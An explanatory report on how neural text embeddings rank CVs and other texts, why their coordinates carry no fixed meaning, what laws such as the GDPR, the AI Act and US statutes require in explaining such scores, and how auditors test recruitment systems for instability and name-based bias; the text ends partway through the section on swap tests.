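# Explaining neural embedding models used in decisions about people

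## What a text embedding is and why its numbers have no set meaning

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, produces to represent a text. The encoder gives a one-line post and a three-page CV lists of the same length, often a thousand numbers or more, so a computer can compare, rank or classify texts by doing arithmetic on their lists. Recruitment firms rank applicants this way, and the same arithmetic can sort social media posts or medical notes.

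An applicant left out by such a ranking may ask why, which is hard to answer because the numbers in an embedding have no set meaning. The 212th number in a CV's embedding doesn't stand for a known attribute such as income or age, the way an entry in a credit file does. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who build CV-matching systems, describe this in *ConFit v3* as a limit on using embeddings in practice, because the ranking is based entirely on these numbers and comes with no reason why one candidate is placed above another.

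One match serves as the example throughout. A job advert asks for experience in "street lighting maintenance", and an applicant's CV lists "installation of public lighting networks". A recruiter can tell that the two belong together, though they share only the word "lighting". *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, uses this pair to show what older keyword systems missed.

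### From text to embedding

The encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the recruiting data that Yu and colleagues used, the average CV had about 1,238 tokens and the average job post had 576. Each token starts out as its own list of numbers, or vector.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix that includes information from other tokens. After one layer, the vector for "lighting" depends on "public" and "networks", and by the last layer it can depend on the whole CV. In many current encoders, including *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), each token's vector depends on the text both before and after it.

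At this point there are still 1,238 vectors. Pooling reduces them to one. The commonest method, mean pooling, takes the average: if x₁ to xₙ are the final token vectors of the CV, its embedding is

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

Some encoders instead keep only the vector of a dedicated summary token (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026) or of the last token. Many systems then rescale the resulting vector so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is 1. The three *Giga-Embeddings* encoders output vectors of 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 numbers. Each position in a vector is a dimension, and the number in that position is a coordinate.

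No engineer decides what a dimension should stand for. Training settles the numbers, and the training objective matters for what follows. Yashwant and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder on batches of N adverts, each paired with a CV that suited it. Write aᵢ for the embedding of advert i, cⱼ for the embedding of CV j, and aᵢ · cⱼ for their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For each advert, training lowers the quantity

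−log [ exp(τ aᵢ · cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ aᵢ · cⱼ) ],

where τ is a fixed scale. The quantity is small when the advert's dot product with its own CV is much larger than with the other N − 1 CVs in the batch. The embeddings enter this formula only through their dot products.

### Two ways to decide with an embedding

The staffing company can compare the advert with the CV directly, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, c) = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖),

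where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and lies between −1 and 1. For embeddings of length 1 it is simply the dot product. The company computes the embedding of every CV once, stores them all, embeds each advert when it arrives, and ranks the CVs by their cosine with it.

Or the company can train a classifier on top of the embedding. It collects old CVs, with a record of which applicants recruiters invited to interview, and fits

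p = σ(w · c + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here p is the estimated probability of an invitation, w is a list of weights, one per dimension, and b is a constant. This linear classifier seems explainable because each dimension's contribution to the score is its weight times its coordinate, just as with income and age in a credit model.

### The rotation argument

Suppose someone rotates every embedding in the system by the same matrix Q. A rotation matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I: turning and then turning back changes nothing. For any advert a and CV c,

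(Qa) · (Qc) = aᵀQᵀQc = aᵀc = a · c.

The coordinates change throughout, but all dot products stay the same. So do all lengths, since a squared length is the dot product of a vector with itself, and so do all cosines and rankings. If we also replace the classifier's weights w with Qw, then (Qw) · (Qc) = w · c, and every applicant keeps exactly the same probability.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the advert is (1, 0) and the CV is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and the classifier has weights (2, −1) and b = 0. We then rotate all three vectors by 45 degrees.

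| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| CV | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99) |
| Cosine, split by dimension | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6 |
| Classifier weights | (2, −1) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| Classifier score, split by dimension | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 |

The second dimension of the CV counted against the applicant before the turn, but afterwards it counts in the applicant's favour and the first dimension counts against. Both calculations are correct and describe the same decision, and the system's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

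The rotation matters even if nobody performs it, because training could have ended in either position. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, point out that the training objectives of embedding models usually depend only on distances or dot products. Rotating or reflecting the embeddings therefore leaves the training result unchanged, so the embeddings are "under-specified". *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) made much the same point about vectors for single words.

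Experiments support this. Maystre and colleagues took seven public text encoders and embedded documents with one and search queries with another. Search failed almost completely, but it worked after they fitted a single rotation between each pair of encoders. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained separately, each on a different language. Using the raw coordinates, sentences could be matched to their translations 0.2% of the time. One rotation raised that to 88.7%. The match is imperfect, so the models differ by more than a rotation, but comparing them coordinate by coordinate misses most of what they have in common.

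Retraining the classifier does not give the numbers a set meaning. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) restates a theorem that covers any network with a fully connected first layer, if its starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction and it is trained by gradient descent. Rotating all the inputs and retraining such a network leaves its predictions unchanged, apart from variation due to the random starting weights. Rotation can change the predictions of methods that handle coordinates one at a time, such as decision trees, but the coordinates they select still have no assigned meaning.

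The argument proves that a coordinate need not mean anything, but some coordinates still might. Some recent encoders, including Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding, use Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of the list usable on its own. Maystre and colleagues found that the leading 16 to 32 dimensions of one such model tend to line up with the leading dimensions of another. That gives the dimensions a rough order of importance, but one can still rotate within the leading block without losing anything. Trained encoders can also have a few unusually large "rogue" dimensions that dominate the cosine.

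Rotating an embedding space preserves its geometry, including distances, angles, and which texts are neighbours. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore study the coordinate system and the shape of the space separately in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* Explanation methods have to work with either the shape or the words of the text. Sparse autoencoders, for example, work with the shape by rewriting an embedding as a few active features for people to label.

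### What a word-count model offers instead

Older systems represented a text by counting its words, with one dimension per word in the vocabulary. Ignoring "of", the CV phrase has four different words and the advert phrase has three, and they share "lighting". The dot product is 1, the lengths are √4 and √3, and the cosine is 1 / (2 × 1.73) = 0.29. All of the 0.29 comes from "lighting". An applicant can check this explanation by hand and see what to change.

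Rotating word-count vectors would also leave the cosine between them unchanged. But someone fixed the meaning of each dimension before calculating anything, so there is a right set of axes to go back to, which an encoder lacks. Early models of word meaning were still readable in this sense, because each dimension counted how often a word occurred near some other word. According to *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025), this readability was lost when models such as Word2Vec and GloVe condensed the counts into fewer dimensions.

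Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, note that word-count representations are very transparent but cannot match paraphrases, and do relatively poorly on standard tests. An embedding system, though opaque, may well find the job that word counts would miss for the applicant with the lighting networks. Yashwant and colleagues still run a keyword search alongside the embeddings, because embeddings can underweight short exact terms such as licence classes and certification codes, which determine whether someone may legally do the work.

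### Why finding the right axes would not be enough

Suppose a researcher did find a rotation after which some axes lined up with things people care about. Several obstacles would remain.

A single property usually spreads over many dimensions. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites an experiment by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly deleting up to half of an embedding's dimensions only slightly worsened search and classification. This suggests that no one dimension carries much information that the others lack. The number of dimensions that can be removed without much loss depends on the encoder. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two encoders classified texts almost as well with 8 dimensions (0.2% of the original number for one of them) as with all of them. Cutting another encoder, E5-large, to 128 dimensions lowered its score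 by about 13 points.

Each dimension must also encode many properties at once, because CVs differ in far more than a thousand ways and the vector has only a thousand dimensions. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues describe grammar, nuances of context and superficial cues as "commingled" in the pooled vector (*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, 2025).

Because information is spread across an embedding, a classifier can detect a property that barely affects cosine similarity. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven encoders on sentences from film reviews. A probe, meaning a simple model trained to predict a named property from an embedding, told positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet the cosine similarity of pairs with the same sentiment was on average only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than that of pairs with opposite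 sentiment. In the encoders for which Moghadasi gives the figure, the direction that separates positive from negative held between 2.4% and 6.7% of the total variation. A classifier can rely entirely on that direction, but it has little effect on cosine similarity, which sums over all directions. Moghadasi acknowledges that a small average gap does not rule out good rankings, and the size of the gap depends partly on how tightly an encoder packs its embeddings. Still, a classifier could rely heavily on the tone of a cover letter while a cosine ranking built on the same embeddings barely changed with it, so an explanation of one would not explain the other.

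Context mixing causes a different kind of trouble. With mean pooling, the dot product of CV and advert splits exactly into one share per token:

c · a = (x₁ · a + x₂ · a + … + xₙ · a) / n.

An attribution is a set of numbers showing how much each part of the input contributed to the output. These shares are not an attribution of the score to the words of the CV, because the final vector in the position of "lighting" no longer represents that word alone. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) stresses that each token takes in information from the whole document before pooling begins. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) adds measurements from two models suggesting that attention tends to bring the token vectors of one text closer together, making them harder to tell apart. If the applicant deleted "lighting", the score would not fall by that word's share, because all the other vectors would change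 too.

Opitz and colleagues note that a cosine of 0.6 may reflect the same meaning, a related topic, relevance to a query, or mere overlap of words. Style can also affect the score. The same combination of mean pooling and cosine is the standard baseline for testing whether two texts have the same author, according to *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026). What the score measures depends on the pairs used in training. Small words that greatly change the meaning can have little effect on it. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while a negated version scored 0.98. A CV that says the applicant does not hold a licence might score about as well as one that says they do.

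A cosine of 0.6 also means different things under different encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, computed the average cosine between random pairs of Reddit comments with three encoders and got 0.924, 0.520 and 0.111. A score of 0.6 would be far below average with the first, ordinary with the second and unusually high with the third. Text length can also affect the score. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to 10 words and then to 150, the average cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612 under the second encoder but barely changed under the third. The study used Reddit comments rather than CVs, and the size of the effect in recruitment is unknown. Even so, there is little basis for telling an applicant that a raw cosine of 0.6 is a "60% match".

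### The vocabulary of explanation

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) sets out most of the distinctions the field relies on. It lists CV screening among the high-stakes uses of language models.

A post-hoc explanation is produced after a model has been trained, without changing the model. An example is highlighting the words in the CV that seem to have raised its score. A model is interpretable by design if its own structure is meant to show how it reaches its output. The word-count model is interpretable by design, and so are the embeddings in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), where each dimension holds the answer, 1 or 0, to a yes/no question about the text. However, Madsen and colleagues warn that often only part of such a model is transparent. For example, an applicant could see that the answer to "Does the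 text mention electrical work?" was no, but not how the network reached that answer.

A local explanation concerns one output, such as a CV's score against a job advert. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, for instance that it generally ranks longer CVs higher. An applicant will mostly want a local explanation, while an auditor will need a global one. Neither follows from the other. For example, a tendency across ten thousand CVs may have had no effect on a particular applicant's score.

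Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how right the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Madsen and colleagues make a closely related distinction between "functionally-grounded" and "human-grounded" evaluation. They expect a trade-off, since more abstract explanations are easier to understand but may reflect the model less well. Suppose the company tells the applicant that the CV ranked low for lack of maintenance experience. The applicant, who has only ever installed lights, finds this convincing. If the score was low because the CV was short, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the applicant cannot tell this from the explanation alone.

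## Deciding what must be explained, and to whom

Anyone explaining a low ranking has to decide which question the explanation will answer before choosing a method. The applicant with the lighting networks may want to know what in the CV lowered its score, what would have raised it, or why the employer relies on such a score at all. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task it helps people do better and describe how they would use the explanation to do it. The experts interviewed in *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini et al., 2025) also saw explainability as dependent on context and audience, and they named vague regulation among their difficulties.

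### Four readers of one score

Suppose the lighting CV ranked 60th out of 200 and the recruiter invited the top 20. At least four people could ask for an explanation, each for a different purpose. The answers in the table are invented.

| Reader | What the reader has to do | An answer that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant (the affected person) | Correct a mistake, contest the result, or apply again | The system compared the CV with the advert. If the CV had mentioned the applicant's two years of repair work, it would have come 15th. |
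| Recruiter (the person taking the decision) | Decide whether to override the ranking | The CV scored low because it describes installing lights rather than maintaining them, which may not matter for this job. |
| Auditor or court | Judge the system and decide who is responsible | Across 10,000 applications, installers ranked well below maintainers with similar experience, under settings that the employer chose. |
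| Developer | Repair the system | The training data rarely paired maintenance adverts with installers' CVs, so the encoder places the two far apart. |

The explanation a developer needs is of no use to the applicant, who can't retrain the encoder. The applicant needs a local explanation, whereas the auditor needs a global one. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* says that most arguments for explainability have focused on the people who receive decisions, and adds an argument based on the needs of the people who make them.

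People also want explanations for different reasons. One is ethical, since someone who loses a chance at a job should be able to understand the decision and object to it. Another is accountability, which requires records that a third party can check, even if the applicant never sees them. A third is safety, which may matter most with medical notes. If a classifier that sorts notes by urgency has learned to rely on the emergency department's letterhead, it will fail on notes from elsewhere, and the hospital needs to discover this before a patient is harmed.

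The standard is looser for scientific understanding. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues from biomedical examples that researchers can learn from explanations of an opaque model, provided they treat the explanations as approximate and test them. A researcher can discard a hypothesis that fails, but an applicant who receives a wrong explanation has usually lost the job by the time anyone discovers the error. What needs explaining may also differ. Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, notes that "black box" can refer to the details of a model or to details concerning its outcomes. Explaining the encoder can address why it scored installers low, but it won't settle why recruiters invited fewer installers in the past, which is a question about people.

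### Robbins's argument against explanations

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that post-hoc explanations of individual outputs have no ethical value. He starts with whether anyone can check the output. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will confirm or refute it, and the doctor gains no further control from learning which edge pattern led to the classification. Hiring has no equivalent test. Robbins calls outputs such as "best candidate" ideals, because even if the person hired does well, someone better may have been among those rejected. The considerations behind the choice must be judged instead, so an explanation seems most necessary here.

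Robbins thinks it fails here too. Machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people cannot put into words, so any explanation in words is a translation. People can judge a translation only if they know the source language, in which case they don't need it. If an explanation showed that a lender's system relied on race, the user could reject the output. But a lender would normally leave race out of the data, and the system could still reconstruct it from a combination of address, name and other features that no one recognises as a stand-in for race. Robbins compares the explanation method to an outside committee that guesses a hiring committee's reasoning from the applications and the eventual hire, without speaking to its members.

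Robbins accepts that explanations can contribute to knowledge. An explanation that identifies an unexpected feature in a cancer classifier could suggest something to test, even if it matches the model imperfectly. Robbins denies that explanations have even this value in hiring, because identifying a criterion does not justify it. Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models wherever interpretability is required.

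The translation argument seems too strong, because an explanation can be evaluated by testing what it predicts about the system's behaviour. If an explanation attributes the low score to missing maintenance experience, the company can add a sentence about maintenance, run the system again and see whether the score rises. It can repeat this thousands of times, which it could not do with a hiring committee. These tests do not recover the whole pattern inside the system, and explanation methods often do badly on them, as the later evidence on faithfulness shows.

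Robbins's example of race also supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. If an explanation shows that the system relied on a stand-in for race, the user has good grounds to reject the output, though the absence of such a finding doesn't prove that the system ignored race. Robbins asks mainly whether an explanation helps the user of a system evaluate its output, but an applicant may only need to learn that the encoder read just the first page of the CV. Anyone can check that error without a theory of what makes a good candidate.

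Robbins's claim that a criterion needs a justification is better supported. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) separates motivating reasons, which moved a decision-maker, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the decision. It argues that explanations of algorithms need motivating reasons but can't supply them. A justification needs only normative reasons, so people can trust a justifiable model that nobody can explain. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* also denies that current methods show a model's reasons. On this view, the employer, not the software, has to defend the preference for maintenance experience. That defence would not show whether the system misread this particular CV, so the applicant has a use for both a justification and an explanation.

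### What the GDPR requires

European Union law answers part of this question. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to automated decision-making can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out, the regulation explicitly mentions explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that there is "a genuine right to an explanation".

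The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the agency's duty fulfilled. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert proposed that the agency disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that it provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers,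 so that CK could check the agency's answer.

The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data the system used. It did not adopt the expert's list. Unless she understands the reasons for the decision, she cannot effectively use her right to express a view on it and contest it. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The system's owner must explain it even if it is complex. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

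The word "actually" in this test makes faithfulness a legal matter. CK had received a simple, plausible account of a calculation, but that calculation seemed to lead to the opposite of the result that lost her the contract. The Court held that, if the Austrian court found such a difference, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the real result. The same objection would apply to an employer that attributes an applicant's score to missing maintenance experience when the length of the CV determined it.

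The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled that a company which believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court found an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret incompatible with the GDPR. Other people's data will matter in recruitment, because a place in a ranking depends on everyone else's CV. An applicant might need to know how the 20th candidate scored, but the employer cannot simply send them that candidate's file.

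These rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. If a recruiter looks at the ranking before inviting anyone, whether the rule still applies depends on how much weight the ranking carries. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case, the Court treated a credit score as itself the automated decision where the lender gave it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who never looks below 20th place. The GDPR may also change. A draft regulation amending it was still before the European Parliament when Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reviewed the position in August.

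### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

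Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose recruiter used independent judgement. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski summarises them, human involvement also has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) interprets Article 86 in line with the GDPR and asks for guidelines that would make explanations actionable and link them to redress.

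It is less clear when applicants could first use Article 86, but on a plain reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act became generally applicable on that date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for the right. A few days earlier, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not change its wording.

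Two other provisions complicate that reading. Article 6, which determines when a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part, so an employer could argue that no recruitment system has that status yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The employer has a stronger argument in the new Article 111(2). It covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply. The whole regulation binds the "operators" of these systems, including the organisations that use them, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this would exempt an employer using today's CV ranker from Article 86 until someone substantially redesigns it after December 2027. But the recital behind the provision refers to the provider's obligations, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes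 the exemption as covering the high-risk requirements. Neither that update nor the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) addresses what happens to Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An applicant rejected by a private employer in late 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

### Notice duties and lawsuits in the United States

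Many countries give people no right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds none in India, whose data protection act gives people only a summary of their data and its processing. The United States has no general federal right either, but it imposes duties on particular sectors. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

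The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that outside agencies compile about people for purposes such as lending and hiring. An employer that intends to reject a job applicant because of such a report must first give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. After the rejection, it must name the agency and explain how to dispute errors. The applicant therefore sees the data, but the employer need not give its reasons. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, applicants argue that assessments produced by the recruitment software company Eightfold are consumer reports under the Act. If they are right, these duties would apply to scores that applicants currently never see.

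*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination case, but it bears on explanation because it concerns who is responsible for a score. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) follows the case up to November 2026. One of the disputed tools compares the skills in a job advert with those in a CV and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. In July 2024 the court allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. It reasoned that they had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools take part in hiring by rejecting and recommending candidates, unlike a spreadsheet that filters out everyone over 40.

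In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. It covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features because an employer had switched them on, and excludes anyone an employer screened solely on its own criteria. An explanation that merges the employer's filters with the software's score would hide this distinction, on which responsibility depends.

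The applicants have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026 the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, and held that legal privilege protects the company's bias tests of the skills-matching tool. In July it found that Workday did not possess the customers' data, which is kept in separate accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. Strydom concludes that employers who want to show that their screening is fair will need their own evidence. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. It will hear the request for a full class action on 9 March 2027.

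### Whether current methods can meet the law

Several legal writers doubt that technical explanations can do what these laws require. According to SmarterArticles, a legal scholar in Poland calls them a "regulatory fiction". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues for "justifiable" AI instead, using credit scoring as its example. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* asks whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of outputs suit the purpose.

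*An uninterpretable right* gives a deeper reason for doubt. It argues that legal explanations presuppose both an intelligible chain of causes and a justification, and that most modern machine learning systems can provide neither in a meaningful way. The point about justification is persuasive, for the reasons Robbins gives, but the point about causes needs qualifying. An employer can alter a CV, run the same system again and observe the effect, which is causal evidence even when nobody can follow the calculation in between. The Court of Justice also asked for the principles that the credit agency had applied, not for a justification of them.

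Embeddings make the Court's suggestion about different data harder to follow. The expert in CK's case listed factors such as date of birth, address and sex, which an agency can vary one at a time, but a CV of more than 1,000 tokens has no such list. One rewrite might lift the lighting CV into the top 20 by adding "maintenance", another by cutting a paragraph about hobbies, and a third by inventing a qualification. The employer has to choose which of these to report, and the choice can mislead even if every statement is true. The employer can also accurately tell the applicant that the system ranked CVs by their similarity to the advert, but this applies equally to all 200 people. A reason specific to one of them has to come from a tested explanation method.

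### What an explanation of an embedding-based score must contain

The GDPR judgment and Article 86 suggest a list of contents, which the *Mobley* rulings help to sharpen. It is an inference from those rules and not an official checklist. The applicant should receive:

1. The role of the score in the decision: whether it merely sorted the CVs, removed everyone below a certain place, or rejected people without a recruiter looking. Filters that the employer set itself, such as a required licence, belong here as separate items.
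2. The score and the rank, with the cut-off and the range of scores that the same encoder gave for that job, since a raw cosine means little by itself.
3. The text that the system used, including whether it contained the applicant's name, address or date of birth. If the encoder read only the first 512 tokens, the applicant needs to know which part of the CV it missed.
4. A plain account of the procedure actually applied, covering what the system compared the CV with and what sort of examples it learned from.
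5. The main reasons for this result, with at least one truthful change to the CV that would have altered it. The employer should have checked the change by running the same version of the system, and should add that other changes might have worked too.
6. A person to contact who can correct the data, hear the applicant's objections and review the decision.

An authority or court may need much more, including the version of the encoder, the employer's settings and the other applicants' scores. The employer should keep these from the day of the decision, because it may be unable to reproduce the ranking after an update to the encoder.

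## Testing how the system treats people before explaining it

Any explanation of a score relies on the score responding to the CV's content in a stable way. Suppose the lighting CV ranks 60th in the morning and 15th in the afternoon, with nothing changed. Missing maintenance experience can't explain why it fell outside the top 20 in the morning, because the experience was missing both times. Or suppose the CV rises to 15th when the applicant's first name changes from Tamika to Kristine. A list of missing skills might then be accurate but leave out the name, which decided the result.

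An employer or auditor can check for both problems without opening the model, by submitting texts and recording what comes back.

### What surrounds the embedding

These tests should run on the whole system, because the embedding is only one part of it. In the staffing system that Yashwant and colleagues describe, a large language model first turns each job order into a short search text and a list of keywords. The database then merges the cosine ranking with the keyword ranking, using a method called reciprocal rank fusion. Each candidate's merged score is

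1 / (k + rank by embedding) + 1 / (k + rank by keywords),

where k is a constant, commonly 60. If the lighting CV came 12th by embedding and 150th by keywords, it would score 1/72 + 1/210 = 0.0187, ahead of a CV that came 60th on both lists (0.0167). Filters for distance, availability and clients' exclusion lists also decide who appears at all. Yu and colleagues add another stage, in which a language model re-orders the 20 CVs that the embeddings placed highest. A CV in 21st place never reaches that model.

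An encoder in normal use gives the same text the same embedding, apart from tiny rounding differences. Language models that generate text often vary their output, so when a system uses them to parse and re-rank, most of its run-to-run variation probably comes from those stages. Storing and reusing the parsed text removes some of this variation.

### Submitting the same CV again

The repeat test has three steps:

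1. Submit one CV to one advert at least ten times, with the other applicants unchanged.
2. Submit the same CV once to each of ten identical copies of the advert. If the scores vary here but not in the first step, the system is probably reading the advert differently each time.
3. Record the score, the rank and the side of the cut-off on which each submission falls.

A one-point spread matters little to someone far from the cut-off, so the most useful result is the share of submissions whose outcome changes.

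Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in this way in January and February 2026. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers opened free trial accounts as an employer and posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members wrote plain CVs based on their real careers, one for each job. They submitted each CV once to every copy of the matching advert, and then ten times to a single copy.

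Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that Talenteria scored the same legal officer CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the same technologist CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Talenteria's scores also varied when all ten submissions went to one advert, so differences between adverts cannot fully explain the variation. Manatal scored the technologist CV more consistently, giving it 28% in eight of ten cases.

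The researchers then set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6, a cutoff in the middle of the legal officer scores. The filter was unreliable. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left three legal officer applications unsorted. An applicant asking about one of these rejections would need to hear about the faulty filter as well as the score.

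The staff members also had ChatGPT write a CV for each job, giving it their name, their previous jobs and the full advert. These CVs scored higher on both platforms, although they contained unfilled placeholders for details such as a degree or dissertation topic. On Talenteria, the technologist version scored 4.57 every time except once, when it scored 4.4, which was still higher than the human-written CV's best score. The ChatGPT CVs' scores weren't always stable either. Manatal gave identical submissions of one of them scores of 55% and 78%. Privacy International suggests that keyword matching explains why the ChatGPT CVs scored higher, but the comparison can't isolate the cause because the two kinds of CV differed in wording, detail and layout.

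### How the platforms account for their scores

Both platforms gave written summaries with their scores, and the wording varied between identical candidates. Talenteria gave one candidate a score of 7 out of 10, and its summary described the candidate as having less than three years of relevant experience, below "the 7-year threshold for a higher score". Neither platform showed how it turned the text into a number. When the researchers added a language requirement to a Manatal advert, the score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CVs listed no language qualifications.

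In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that its scoring "may involve some variability" and compared this to recruiters weighing the same CV differently. It said it did not deliberately favour CVs written by AI, but that a CV tailored to the advert may seem a better match because it shares more of the advert's terms. The tested version used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation and, by default, broad criteria such as experience, skills and education. Talenteria says it now uses GPT-5 models, extracts more specific criteria from each advert, and lets recruiters override the score. It also releases a new version about once a month, so the results of a repeat test soon go out of date.

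Manatal did not reply. Its help page, *AI Candidate Recommendations*, says that the beta version of its matching feature uses a language model to extract up to ten criteria from an advert, and that recruiters can weight them. The automatic extraction runs only once per advert, so ten identical adverts could have ended up with ten different lists of criteria. This might account for some of the variation on Manatal, though nobody has confirmed it.

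The investigation does not establish that either product uses embeddings. Talenteria's reply suggests that a language model produces its scores, and Manatal mentions only "a general AI model". The findings cover two recruitment products in early 2026, tested with two people's CVs, and are not evidence about encoders, but the test works on any system that returns a score.

### Changing one attribute

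A swap test compares two versions of a CV that differ in a single respect. The tester changes the applicant's name, for example, leaves every competing CV as it was, and ranks each version separately against them. The effect is

Δ = rank of the altered CV − rank of the original.

If the lighting CV moves from 60th to 15th, Δ is −45. The tester repeats this with many CVs, names and adverts, and checks how large the changes are and whether they favour one group.

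The test also needs a control, a change that should not matter and does not signal the person's group. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The study tested four commercial encoders from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral on 154 job adverts, using 525 generated CVs and 1,175 from a public collection. The researchers took the five CVs that ranked highest for each advert, changed the names to signal another race or gender, and counted how many fell out of the top five. On average, 45.75% did. For the top 100, more than 12% fell out with every encoder.

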